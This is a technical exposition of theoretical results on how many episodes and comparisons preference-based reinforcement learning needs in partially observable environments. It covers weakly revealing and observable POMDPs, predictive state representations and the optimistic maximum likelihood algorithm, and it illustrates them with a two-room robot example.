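# Sample-complexity guarantees for preference-based reinforcement learning in tractable classes of POMDPs

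## Learning from comparisons when the state is hidden

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner improves its behaviour by acting in an environment and collecting numerical rewards. In preference-based reinforcement learning, an evaluator, usually a person, compares two records of the learner's behaviour, and the learner receives only the evaluator's preference instead of numerical rewards. Designers use this method when a good reward function is hard to write down, as in robotics or language model training.

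Theorists want to know how many trials and how many comparisons a preference-based learner needs before it behaves almost as well as possible. Most of their results assume that the learner sees the full state of its environment, but in many applications it does not. A robot has noisy sensors, and a dialogue system sees a user's words but not the user's goals. The usual model for these cases is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which dates back to 1965 work by Karl Johan Åström. In some POMDPs, the observations reveal so little about the state that any learner needs a number of trials exponential in the length of the task, even with ordinary rewards. Guarantees therefore cover restricted classes, such as weakly revealing POMDPs, whose observations carry enough information about the state. Theorists also want to know how much of these guarantees still holds when the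 learner receives comparisons instead of rewards.

### Episodes, policies and beliefs

Learning proceeds in episodes of $H$ steps. In the formulation of *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022), a POMDP has $S$ hidden states, $A$ actions and $O$ possible observations. The environment draws the first state $s_1$ from a fixed distribution. At step $h$, it emits an observation $o_h$ with probability $\mathbb{O}_h(o_h \mid s_h)$, the learner chooses an action $a_h$, and the state changes to $s_{h+1}$ with probability $\mathbb{T}_h(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h)$. At the end of the episode, the learner has the trajectory $\tau = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_H, a_H)$, which does not include the states.

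In a simple example, a robot starts each episode in one of two rooms, the kitchen or the workshop, with equal probability. Its light sensor reads "bright" with probability 0.8 in the kitchen and 0.2 in the workshop. Its two commands are "wait", which leaves it where it is, and "cross", which takes it to the other room. An episode lasts four steps, so $S = A = O = 2$ and $H = 4$. The utility $u(\tau)$, the score of a trajectory $\tau$, is 1 if the fourth reading is bright and 0 otherwise, so the robot's best strategy is to finish in the kitchen. The learner knows none of these numbers in advance.

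A history-dependent policy $\pi$ gives, for every history $(o_1, a_1, \dots, o_h)$, a probability distribution over the next action. Its value $V^\pi$ is the expected utility of the trajectories it produces, and $V^\star$ is the highest value that any policy reaches. A robot that always waits has value 0.5. One that crosses whenever the current reading is dark has value 0.68, the highest possible for a policy that uses only the current reading. A robot that waits for three readings and then crosses if at least two were dark finishes in the kitchen with probability 0.896, which gives a value of about 0.738. This is $V^\star$, so using memory raises the best achievable value by about 0.06 in this problem.

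The reason is that the same reading can follow very different evidence. A belief is the probability distribution over the current state given the history so far. After action $a_h$ and a new observation $o_{h+1}$, Bayes' rule updates the belief $b_h$ to

$$b_{h+1}(s') \;\propto\; \mathbb{O}_{h+1}(o_{h+1} \mid s') \sum_{s} \mathbb{T}_h(s' \mid s, a_h)\, b_h(s),$$

where the sum predicts the next state, the first factor reweights the prediction by the observation, and a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one. If the waiting robot reads bright, bright, dark, its belief in the kitchen is 0.8 and it should stay. If it reads dark three times, the belief is about 0.015 and it should cross. The last reading is the same in both cases. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, call this state aliasing, and point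 out that a reward model fed only the current observation cannot tell such histories apart.

The best policy may depend on the past even when every state is visible. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) allows a utility that scores the trajectory as a whole instead of adding up scores for single steps, so what the robot did at step 1 can change what is worth doing at step 4. In a POMDP, the policy may need memory both for this reason and because the state is hidden. Liu and colleagues work with rewards that add up over observations, but they remark that their results also hold for a reward that depends on the entire trajectory and arrives at its end. This extension makes their theory usable for preferences over trajectories.

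### One bit per pair

In the basic protocol, the learner chooses two policies, runs each for one episode, and shows the two trajectories, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, to an evaluator, who returns one bit indicating which is preferred. The evaluator prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ with probability $\sigma(u(\tau) - u(\tau'))$, where $\sigma$ is a link function. With the logistic link, the evaluator prefers a robot log that ends bright to one that ends dark with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, and picks the worse log the other 27% of the time.

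Variants differ in where the second trajectory comes from. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) let the learner store one trajectory at the start and compare later ones with it. They require both trajectories to come from actual episodes, because people may judge invented ones badly. A learner may also run episodes without asking for a comparison.

### Three measures of cost

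Sample complexity is the number of episodes the learner needs to output, with high probability, a policy whose value is at least $V^\star - \varepsilon$. Query complexity is the number of comparisons it requests in the process. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) distinguished the two in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* because human answers often cost more than exploration. They measured sample complexity in steps instead of episodes. As an example of how scarce human feedback can be, Wu and Sun (2023) note in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* that the training data of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, contained only about 30,000 pieces of it. Their algorithm requests a comparison only when its prediction of the answer is uncertain.

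In the robot example, the number of episodes needed can differ greatly from the number of comparisons needed. To find out how reliable its sensor is, the learner can wait through whole episodes and record how often the first two readings agree. Reducing the standard error of that frequency to one percentage point takes about 2,200 episodes and no comparisons. Suppose instead that the learner already knows that only the last reading matters, and wants to know whether the evaluator prefers it bright or dark. With only two stored episodes, one ending bright and one ending dark, it can ask the evaluator to compare their logs 25 times. If the answers are independent, the majority is right with probability above 99%.

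Queries can outnumber episodes. For finite environments with visible states, where the evaluator compares single state-action pairs, Wang and colleagues prove bounds of order $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2S^2A^2/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the link function. The query bound grows quadratically in $SA$, while the episode bound grows linearly, partly because their method asks the evaluator about the same pair many times.

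Regret is the total value the learner loses while it learns. Over $T$ episodes it is $\sum_{t}(V^\star - V^{\pi_t})$, where $\pi_t$ is the policy of episode $t$. The robot lost about 0.238 in each of the 2,200 episodes of waiting, or some 520 in total, however good the policy it names afterwards. Low regret implies low sample complexity. If regret stays below $C\sqrt{T}$, then a policy picked at random from those the learner played falls short of the optimal value by at most $C/\sqrt{T}$ on average, which is below $\varepsilon$ once $T$ exceeds $C^2/\varepsilon^2$. Low sample complexity, however, does not imply low regret. For one harder class of POMDPs, Liu and colleagues use an algorithm that takes random actions in the later part of its episodes. It finds a good policy in polynomially many episodes, but its regret in general grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Stopping the exploration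 at a well-chosen point and playing the policy found so far reduces the growth to $T^{2/3}$, which is still worse than $\sqrt{T}$.

When a learner plays two policies every round, it is natural to count the regret of both. Dueling regret is $\sum_{t}(2V^\star - V^{\pi_t^1} - V^{\pi_t^2})$. Wu and Sun use this sum as is, and Pacchiano and colleagues divide it by two. A learner that keeps replaying a poor policy for comparison keeps adding to its regret, even if its other policy is optimal.

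### Two things to infer

The dynamics have to be inferred from the observations, which is difficult because different dynamics can produce the same rate of agreement between neighbouring readings. When the robot waits, neighbouring readings agree 68% of the time. This could be because the robot stays put and its sensor is right 80% of the time, or because the sensor is perfect and the robot drifts into the other room with probability 0.32 at every step. Collecting more neighbouring pairs can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing the first and third readings can, because they agree 68% of the time if the robot stays put and about 56% if it drifts. Information about hidden dynamics is contained in patterns that span several steps, and how long those patterns must be is one of the things that distinguishes easy POMDPs from hard ones.

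The utility is a separate unknown. The robot has $(OA)^H = 256$ possible trajectories, so a learner with no prior knowledge would have to treat the utility as a table of 256 numbers. With ten observations, ten actions and ten steps, the table has $10^{20}$ entries. Each comparison supplies at most one bit about the utility. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes the further problem of credit assignment, which arises because a comparison covers two whole trajectories and does not show which step led to the preference. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that even a single numerical score per episode would be stronger feedback. Every guarantee therefore assumes some structure in the utility, for instance that it is linear in known features or that its class has a small eluder dimension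 (roughly, that a learner who has fitted the earlier data can make only a limited number of large errors on new trajectories).

The two problems separate neatly in one respect. If $\theta$ stands for the dynamics, the probability of seeing trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$ and then a preference for $\tau$ is

$$\mathbb{P}_\theta^{\pi}(\tau)\;\mathbb{P}_\theta^{\pi'}(\tau')\;\sigma\big(u(\tau)-u(\tau')\big).$$

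The first two factors contain only the dynamics and the last contains only the utility, so the learner can fit the dynamics and the utility separately, each to its own data. This separation requires $u$ to be a function of what the learner observes. If the evaluator's judgement depended on the actual room, the answer would also carry information about the hidden state, and the product would no longer split. Even when it does split, the two problems remain linked through exploration, because the learner must know how to produce informative trajectories before it can compare them.

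### Plausible models and optimism

Most algorithms with guarantees for POMDPs use three ideas. The first is to measure how wrong a model is by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. This equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, so it lies between 0 and 1. The sensor's distributions in the two rooms, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), are 0.6 apart. For the waiting robot, the distance between the noisy-sensor model and the drifting model is 0 over the first two readings and about 0.115 over the first three.

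The distance is useful because it bounds errors in value. If utilities lie between 0 and $B$, and two models give trajectory distributions at distance $d$ under some policy, then the policy's values in the two models differ by at most $Bd$. A learner can therefore get the hidden states quite wrong and still choose a good policy, as long as it predicts trajectories accurately. Zolnouri and Cayci use the same distance to measure how far the belief computed from a learned model is from the belief computed from the true model.

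A confidence set contains the models that the data have not yet ruled out. Liu and colleagues keep every model whose log-likelihood on all trajectories so far is within a margin $\beta$ of the best. A margin of zero would leave only the best-fitting model, which may fit best only by chance. They set $\beta$ on the order of $H(S^2A + SO)$, up to logarithmic factors, so that the true model stays in the set with high probability. Here $S^2A + SO$ is the number of entries in the transition and emission tables for one step, which is 12 for the robot. If the learner uses the first three readings of each waiting episode, the drifting model's log-likelihood falls behind the true model's by about 0.034 per episode, so with $\beta = 10$ the drifting model leaves the set after roughly 300 episodes.

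In the meantime, the learner acts optimistically. It picks the model in the set with the highest achievable value and plays the policy that is best for that model. Early on, the robot's set includes a model with a perfect sensor, in which crossing after a dark reading always leads to a bright one and the value is 1. The learner plays the best policy for this model and soon gets a dark reading that had probability zero under the model, which eliminates the model from the set.

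The argument behind this takes two lines. Write $\theta_t$ for the optimistic model of episode $t$ and $\theta^\star$ for the true one. As long as $\theta^\star$ is in the set, the optimistic value is at least $V^\star$, so

$$V^\star - V^{\pi_t} \;\le\; V^{\pi_t}_{\theta_t} - V^{\pi_t}_{\theta^\star} \;\le\; B \cdot \mathrm{TV}\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi_t}_{\theta_t}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi_t}_{\theta^\star}\big).$$

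The learner loses much only in episodes where its chosen model predicts badly, and it can learn from those episodes. For each class of POMDPs, it remains to prove that a model cannot fit all the past data well and keep predicting badly under new policies. With preferences, the learner keeps a set of plausible utilities as well as a set of plausible models, and is optimistic about both.

### From visible to hidden states

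The first guarantees for preference-based learning covered only problems without hidden states. In 2019 Novoseller and colleagues proved what they believed to be the first regret guarantee for such learning. Their method maintains a Bayesian posterior over dynamics and utilities, draws two samples from it, runs the best policy for each, and updates the posterior with the evaluator's preference between the two results. Regret per step vanishes asymptotically, but the theorem does not give the time this takes. Xu and colleagues objected that the time could be exponential in $H$, and in 2020 gave the first finite-time analysis.

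They also showed why some noise in the evaluator's answers helps. Suppose one policy gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while another always gets 0.01. The first has ten times the value, but an evaluator who never errs prefers the second policy's trajectory nine times out of ten. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that the probability of winning a comparison grows with the difference in value between the policies. Their method explores with artificial rewards and then chooses actions by dueling bandits, a technique for finding the best option from pairwise comparisons. According to the review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the method needs, up to logarithms, $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2 + S^4AH^3/\varepsilon$ steps and $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. Since each episode has $H$ steps, the method needs about as many comparisons as episodes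 when $\varepsilon$ is small.

In 2021, Pacchiano and colleagues proved finite-time regret bounds for utilities linear in $d$ known trajectory features. With known dynamics, the bound is of order $SHd\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. A second algorithm also learns the dynamics, and its regret bound still grows as $\sqrt{T}$. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) moved from finite tables to general function classes, again with visible states. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounded the number of human comparisons by a quantity that depends on the complexity of the reward but not on the dynamics. This is encouraging for POMDPs, where learning the dynamics takes the most samples.

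Each of these works built its own algorithm for preferences. In 2023, Wang and colleagues asked whether that was necessary and gave a general reduction that turns comparisons into approximate rewards for an existing algorithm. Their theorem applies to any environment where a certain complexity measure is small. They list observable and decodable POMDPs as examples, but rely on a 2022 paper by Liu and co-authors to show that these qualify, so the size of the guarantee for these POMDPs depends on that paper's results. More recently, Zolnouri and Cayci started from hidden states. They bound the error in a reward learned from comparisons when beliefs about the state come from an imperfect model, and leave the step from that reward to a good policy for future work.

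## Which POMDPs can be learned from polynomially many episodes

The guarantees for preference-based learning in POMDPs build on results for ordinary rewards. These results identify classes of POMDPs in which the number of episodes needed for learning grows only polynomially with $S$, $A$, $O$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Outside such classes, it can grow exponentially with $H$.

### A lock that gives no feedback

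The standard hard example is a combination lock, which goes back to a 2016 paper by Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford. In Liu and colleagues' version, from *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, the environment has a good state and a bad state, and it starts in the good one. At each of the first $H-1$ steps, one secret action keeps it in the good state, and any other action moves it permanently to the bad state. Both states produce the same observation until the last step, when the learner gets a reward of 1 if the environment is still in the good state and 0 otherwise.

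A learner that enters a wrong sequence into a combination lock finds out only that the sequence is wrong, not which action was the mistake. It therefore has to try whole sequences, of which there are $A^{H-1}$. With $A=10$ actions and $H=10$ steps, that makes a billion. If the learner could see the state, it would notice each mistake at once and open the lock after at most 81 failed episodes. Formally, any algorithm needs $A^{\Omega(H)}$ episodes to find a policy within a constant of the best one with probability at least 1/2. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) credits papers from 1999 and 2005 with algorithms whose episode counts grow as $A^H$, so the worst case is exponential but no worse.

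Learning the lock from comparisons is no easier than learning it from rewards. A learner with rewards can simulate the evaluator by computing the utilities of two trajectories, applying the link function and drawing the comparison bit itself. It can therefore run any preference-based algorithm without needing more episodes. So a lower bound for rewards that are a fixed function of the trajectory also holds for comparisons. This is a deduction, not a theorem of Liu and colleagues, who treat only rewards.

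### How well one observation distinguishes the states

The lock is hard because its two states look the same. To exclude such cases, Liu and colleagues use the emission matrix $\mathbb{O}_h$, which has one column for each state and one row for each observation. A POMDP is $\alpha$-weakly revealing if the $S$-th largest singular value of this matrix is at least $\alpha$ at every step:

$$\sigma_S(\mathbb{O}_h) = \min_{x \neq 0} \frac{\|\mathbb{O}_h x\|_2}{\|x\|_2} \;\ge\; \alpha > 0.$$

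The ratio measures how much the matrix can shrink the difference between two beliefs. When it is close to zero, two quite different beliefs can lead to almost the same distribution of observations. A positive $\alpha$ means the matrix has rank $S$. Liu and colleagues prove that the matrix has rank $S$ exactly when any two mixtures of states with no state in common produce different distributions of observations.

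The robot with two rooms and a light sensor has the emission matrix

$$\mathbb{O} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

with bright readings in the top row and the kitchen in the left column. Its singular values are 1 and 0.6, so $\alpha = 0.6$. For a sensor that is right with probability $p \geq 0.5$, the smaller singular value is $2p-1$.

A smaller $\alpha$ means the robot needs more episodes to estimate how often it starts in the kitchen, even if it knows its sensor's accuracy $p$. If a share $q$ of its first readings is bright, its estimate is $(q-(1-p))/(2p-1)$. Dividing by $2p-1=\alpha$ magnifies every error in $q$. When the true share is one half, reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about $100/\alpha^2$ episodes.

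| Sensor accuracy $p$ | $\alpha$ | Episodes for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 156 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 278 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2,500 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 250,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number suffices |

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) work with a closely related condition, observability, which measures distances by sums of absolute values. A POMDP is $\alpha$-observable if

$$\|\mathbb{O}_h(\nu_1-\nu_2)\|_1 \ge \alpha\,\|\nu_1-\nu_2\|_1$$

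for all pairs of beliefs $\nu_1, \nu_2$. In other words, the total variation distance between the observation distributions must be at least $\alpha$ times the distance between the beliefs. For the robot's symmetric sensor this constant is again $2p-1$. If the sensor instead read bright with probability 0.9 in the kitchen and 0.5 in the workshop, the observability constant would be 0.4 and the smallest singular value about 0.37. Liu and colleagues prove that the observability constant always lies between $\alpha/\sqrt{S}$ and $4\sqrt{O}\,\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the singular value. With finitely many observations, then, a bound that is polynomial in one constant is polynomial in the other.

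A modified lock shows that the number of episodes needed grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. At each step before the last, the observation shows the true state with probability $\alpha$ and is blank otherwise. A learner that plays fewer than about $1/(2\alpha H)$ episodes has a good chance of seeing only blanks, in which case it must again guess action sequences. Liu and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound of order $\min\{1/(\alpha H), A^{H-1}\}$ episodes.

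### Looking several steps ahead

A one-step condition can hold only if there are at least as many observations as states. Suppose the robot's building gains a third room, a corridor, where the sensor reads bright half the time. The sensor also reads bright half the time if the robot is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the workshop, so a single reading can't distinguish this mixture from the corridor. Two readings can distinguish them, because a robot that waits gets two bright readings with probability 0.34 under the mixture and 0.25 in the corridor.

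Liu and colleagues therefore define an $m$-step emission-action matrix. It has a row for each combination of $m$ observations and the $m-1$ actions between them, and a column for each state. Each entry is the probability of those observations when the environment starts in that state and the learner takes those actions. The POMDP is $m$-step $\alpha$-weakly revealing if the $S$-th singular value of this matrix is at least $\alpha$. The $m$-step version of observability uses the distance condition above instead of the singular value. Chen and colleagues define revealing POMDPs through the norm of a generalized inverse of the same matrix, which again gives $\alpha = 0.6$ for the original robot. They prove that every $m$-step $\alpha$-revealing POMDP is also $(m+1)$-step $\alpha$-revealing and that the converse fails, so the class grows with $m$.

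The larger classes take more episodes to learn. The $m$-step condition holds if one sequence of $m-1$ actions separates the states, but the learner doesn't know which one. A combination lock of length $m$ satisfies the condition with $\alpha \ge 1$, because the secret sequence leads to a final observation that reveals the starting state. Learning to open it still takes on the order of $A^{m-1}$ episodes. The number of episodes is exponential only in the window length $m$, so the result is useful only when $m$ is small.

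The follow-up paper *Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound for the case where the learner knows in advance which action sequences are informative. The number of these sequences replaces $A^m$, and each sequence may be as long as the episode.

### Decoding from the past and predicting the future

In an $m$-step decodable POMDP, the last $m$ observations and the actions between them determine the current state through a rule the learner does not know. Efroni and co-authors introduced this class in 2022 as an extension of block MDPs, in which the current observation alone determines the state. Block MDPs are also one-step weakly revealing, with $\alpha \ge 1/\sqrt{O}$.

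For larger $m$, revealing and decodable POMDPs overlap, but neither class contains the other. The original robot is one-step revealing, but it cannot determine with certainty which room it is in from any finite run of noisy readings. In an example of the opposite case, a lamp shows red or green at step 1 and goes dark at step 2, while the hidden state still records the colour. At step 3 the state resets regardless of the colour. The last two observations determine the state at step 2, but no future observation depends on the colour, so the POMDP is not revealing for any $m$.

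Predictive state representations (PSRs) cover both cases because they don't use hidden states. Each step has a matrix with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible future, and each entry is the joint probability of that history and future, given the actions. The rank $r$ of this matrix measures how complicated the process is. In a POMDP, the history affects the future only through the current state, so the matrix is a sum of $S$ rank-one matrices and $r \le S$.

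A matrix of rank $r$ has $r$ columns whose linear combinations give all the others. The futures corresponding to these columns are called core tests, and the vector of their probabilities replaces the belief. For the two-room robot, "the next reading is bright" and "the next reading is dark" can serve as the core tests. If the robot predicts a bright reading with probability 0.74, its belief that it is in the kitchen must be 0.9, which determines the probabilities of all longer futures. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2022) constructs a process for which a POMDP needs exponentially more states than a PSR needs core tests. Some processes of finite rank cannot be represented by any POMDP with finitely many states.

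PSRs include every POMDP, even the combination lock, so a small rank alone does not make them learnable. Liu and colleagues, in *Optimistic MLE*, trace the problem to the weights in the linear combinations. In their hard examples, the weights for some futures add up to $2^H$ or more in absolute value, so a tiny error in the core predictions causes large errors in the others. They call a PSR $\gamma$-well-conditioned if an error of total size 1 in the core predictions changes the predictions of futures by at most $1/\gamma$ in total, whatever policy the learner follows. They prove that one-step $\alpha$-observable POMDPs satisfy this with $\gamma$ of order $\alpha/S$, and $m$-step decodable POMDPs with $\gamma = 1$.

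Two other groups proposed similar conditions at about the same time. Zhan and colleagues require a PSR to be regular. According to *Optimistic MLE*, this requirement excludes some ordinary observable and decodable POMDPs without further assumptions. Chen, Bai and Mei introduced B-stability, which covers revealing POMDPs, decodable POMDPs and regular PSRs. *Optimistic MLE* describes B-stability as similar to well-conditioning.

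### Trajectory probabilities as products of matrices

The proofs for revealing POMDPs rest on a formula for the probability of a trajectory that avoids any explicit sum over hidden states. For each observation $o$ and action $a$, define the observable operator

$$\mathbf{B}_h(o,a) = \mathbb{O}_{h+1}\,\mathbb{T}_{h,a}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathbb{O}_h(o\mid\cdot)\big)\,\mathbb{O}_h^{\dagger},$$

where $\mathbb{T}_{h,a}$ is the transition matrix of action $a$ and $\mathbb{O}_h^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of the emission matrix. From right to left, the factors turn a prediction about the current observation into weights on the states, reweight the states by how likely they were to produce $o$, apply the transition, and predict the next observation. If $\mathbf{b}_0$ is the distribution of the first observation and $\pi(\tau)$ is the product of the policy's action probabilities along $\tau$,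 then

$$\mathbb{P}^\pi(\tau) = \pi(\tau)\;\mathbf{e}_{o_H}^\top\,\mathbf{B}_{H-1}(o_{H-1},a_{H-1})\cdots\mathbf{B}_1(o_1,a_1)\,\mathbf{b}_0 ,$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{o_H}$ picks out the entry for the last observation.

For the robot, the operator for a bright reading followed by waiting works out as

$$\mathbf{B}(\text{bright},\text{wait}) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.84 & -0.16 \\ 0.16 & 0.16\end{pmatrix}.$$

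Applying the operator to $\mathbf{b}_0 = (0.5, 0.5)$ gives $(0.34, 0.16)$, the probabilities that a waiting robot reads bright then bright, and bright then dark, respectively. Applying it again gives $(0.26, 0.08)$, so the probability of three bright readings in a row is 0.26. Because of the negative entry, the operators can't be read as tables of probabilities, but their products still give the correct probabilities.

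Suppose the learned operators $\hat{\mathbf{B}}_h$ are slightly wrong. Replacing the true operators with the learned ones one at a time splits the error of the product into $H$ terms. Each term contains a single error followed by a string of learned operators, which can amplify it. Liu and colleagues show that a single operator can enlarge a vector by a factor of up to $\sqrt{S}/\alpha$, and multiplying this factor over the remaining steps would give a bound exponential in $H$.

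The bound does not explode because neighbouring operators partly cancel. Each operator ends by multiplying with an emission matrix, and the next one begins by undoing this with the pseudoinverse. What remains in the middle of the string is a product of ordinary emission and transition probabilities. When one adds these up over all futures, weighted by the policy, the total for each starting state is 1. Only the first pseudoinverse in the string is left over, so the learner pays the factor $\sqrt{S}/\alpha$ once, however long the episode is. The result is

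$$\sum_{\tau}\big|\mathbb{P}^\pi_{\hat\theta}(\tau)-\mathbb{P}^\pi_{\theta^\star}(\tau)\big| \le \frac{\sqrt{S}}{\alpha}\Big(\|\hat{\mathbf{b}}_0-\mathbf{b}_0\|_1+\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sum_{\tau_h}\pi(\tau_h)\big\|\big(\hat{\mathbf{B}}_h-\mathbf{B}_h\big)(o_h,a_h)\,\mathbf{b}(\tau_{h-1})\big\|_1\Big),$$

where $\tau_h$ is the trajectory up to step $h$ and $\mathbf{b}(\tau_{h-1})$ is the product of the true operators up to step $h-1$, applied to $\mathbf{b}_0$. In the $m$-step case the factor is $A^{m-1}\sqrt{S}/\alpha$.

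An operator error contributes to this sum only in the directions $\mathbf{b}(\tau_{h-1})$ that the policy reaches, and in proportion to how often it reaches them. The learner therefore doesn't need to model how the environment behaves in states it can hardly ever enter. The argument also requires the learned model to be $\alpha$-revealing, because the leftover pseudoinverse belongs to that model. For this reason, the learner needs a lower bound on $\alpha$ before it starts.

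### OMLE with ordinary rewards

Optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE) combines the confidence set and the optimism described earlier. Its inputs are a class $\Theta$ of candidate models, which must contain the true one, and the likelihood margin $\beta$. For weakly revealing POMDPs, $\Theta$ contains only models that satisfy the condition with the given $\alpha$. In each round $k$, the learner takes four steps.

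1. Among all models in the confidence set and all policies, it finds the pair $(\theta^k, \pi^k)$ with the highest predicted value.
2. It derives from $\pi^k$ an exploration policy set $\Pi_{\exp}(\pi^k)$.
3. It runs each policy in this set for one episode and stores the trajectory together with the policy.
4. It updates the confidence set with all the stored data.

After $K$ rounds, the algorithm outputs a policy that picks one of $\pi^1, \dots, \pi^K$ at random at the start of each episode and follows it.

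The exploration policy set depends on the class. In one-step weakly revealing POMDPs it contains only $\pi^k$, because every observation is informative by itself. In the $m$-step case, Liu and colleagues use $H-m+1$ policies, each of which follows $\pi^k$ for a different number of steps, from 0 to $H-m$, and then acts at random. In the three-room building, the robot's optimistic policy might never wait, so the robot would never collect two readings in the same room. The random actions make it wait some of the time. For PSRs, the learner follows $\pi^k$ up to some step, takes one random action, and then carries out the action sequence of a core test.

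The likelihood margin gives the learner a guarantee about the past. With high probability, every model $\theta$ that remains in the confidence set in round $k$ satisfies

$$\sum_{t<k}\;\sum_{\pi\in\Pi_{\exp}(\pi^t)}\mathrm{TV}^2\big(\mathbb{P}^\pi_\theta,\mathbb{P}^\pi_{\theta^\star}\big)\;\le\; c\,\beta$$

for some constant $c$. This bound covers only the old exploration policies, while the learner's loss in round $k$ depends on the new policy $\pi^k$.

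### When a good fit to the past limits future errors

*Optimistic MLE* isolates what a class must satisfy to close this gap. Liu and colleagues, in *Optimistic MLE*, call it the generalized eluder-type condition. It asks for a number $d_\Theta$ and a function $\xi$ such that, whenever the models and policies that OMLE chooses satisfy

$$\sum_{t<k}\;\sum_{\pi\in\Pi_{\exp}(\pi^t)}\mathrm{TV}^2\big(\mathbb{P}^\pi_{\theta^k},\mathbb{P}^\pi_{\theta^\star}\big)\le\Delta\quad\text{for all }k\le K,$$

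they also satisfy

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{TV}\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi^k}_{\theta^k},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^k}_{\theta^\star}\big)\le\xi\big(d_\Theta,K,\Delta,|\Pi_{\exp}|\big).$$

In every class the paper treats, the leading term of $\xi$ is of order $\sqrt{d_\Theta\,\Delta\,|\Pi_{\exp}|\,K}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d_\Theta$ plays the role of an eluder dimension.

The combination lock violates the condition unless $d_\Theta$ is exponentially large. In each round, OMLE can choose a model in which the secret sequence is one it has not yet tried. This model correctly predicts failure for every earlier attempt, so the sum over the past is zero. It predicts certain success for its own policy, which fails, so the total variation distance is 1. This can happen in almost all of the $A^{H-1}$ possible rounds.

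In a weakly revealing POMDP, the errors lie in a low-dimensional space. The operator formula expresses the error that the model of round $k$ makes on the policy of round $t$ as a sum of terms $|w_k^\top x_t|$. The $S$-dimensional vector $w_k$ comes from the errors in the model's operators, and the $S$-dimensional vector $x_t$ comes from the beliefs that the policy reaches. If $w_k$ has a small product with many earlier vectors, it can have a large product with a new vector only if that vector points in a direction that the earlier ones hardly covered, and there are few such directions in $S$ dimensions. In the simplest case, Liu and colleagues show that if $\sum_{t<k}|w_k^\top x_t|$ stays below a bound $C$ for every $k$, then $\sum_k |w_k^\top x_k|$ is at most of order $S(C+1)$ for vectors of bounded length, up to logarithms. Similar lemmas for linear bandits assume a bound on the sum of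 squares. Total variation sums absolute values over all trajectories, so Liu and colleagues needed a version for absolute values, which they derived from a new $\ell_1$ form of the eluder dimension.

If the condition holds and rewards are at most 1 per step, optimism implies that the total shortfall of $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K$ is at most $H\,\xi(d_\Theta,K,c\beta,|\Pi_{\exp}|)$. To make the average shortfall smaller than $\varepsilon$, the learner needs about $H^2 d_\Theta\,\beta\,|\Pi_{\exp}|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, each of which takes $|\Pi_{\exp}|$ episodes. The theorem bounds the regret only if the learner runs only $\pi^k$ in each round $k$, because it doesn't bound the shortfall of any other policies the learner runs.

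### How many episodes are enough

For one-step weakly revealing POMDPs, Liu and colleagues prove that the regret after $T$ episodes is at most of order

$$\frac{S^2AO}{\alpha^2}\sqrt{(S^2A+SO)\,T}\;\times\;\mathrm{poly}(H),$$

up to logarithms. In the $m$-step case, they prove the same kind of bound for the total shortfall of the optimistic policies, with $S^2A^{3m-2}/\alpha^2$ in front of the root. The first two rows of the table below convert these theorems into numbers of episodes by squaring and dividing by $\varepsilon^2$, as in the earlier conversion from regret to sample complexity.

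In August and September 2022, three groups extended these results to PSRs. The bound in *Optimistic MLE* is polynomial in the rank, in $1/\gamma$ and in the number $n$ of action sequences among the core tests. The number of observations enters only through $\beta$, which depends on the size of the model class. For finite tables, $\beta$ is still of order $H(S^2A+SO)$, so the bound still depends on $O$. The advantage appears when there are infinitely many observations, for instance when a sensor reports brightness with Gaussian noise. The bound then remains polynomial if the Gaussians' centres lie far enough apart and different beliefs put sufficiently different weights on them.

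Zhan and colleagues obtain a polynomial bound for an algorithm called CRANE. The bound depends on the logarithm of $O$ and the regularity parameter of the PSR, written $\rho$ here (they write $\alpha$, but it is not the revealing constant). They describe it as the first polynomial bound for PSRs that measures performance against the best policy overall, since earlier methods were compared only with short-memory policies or applied only to special cases.

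Chen, Bai and Mei have the sharpest explicit bound of the three for revealing POMDPs. They measure errors in Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities, and can then use the standard lemma for sums of squares. As Chen and colleagues restate the result, OMLE and two other algorithms find an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy within

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{S^2OA^m\,(1+SA/O)\,H^3}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

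episodes, where the tilde hides logarithms.

| Class | Episodes, up to logarithms and powers of $H$ | Source |
|---|---|---|
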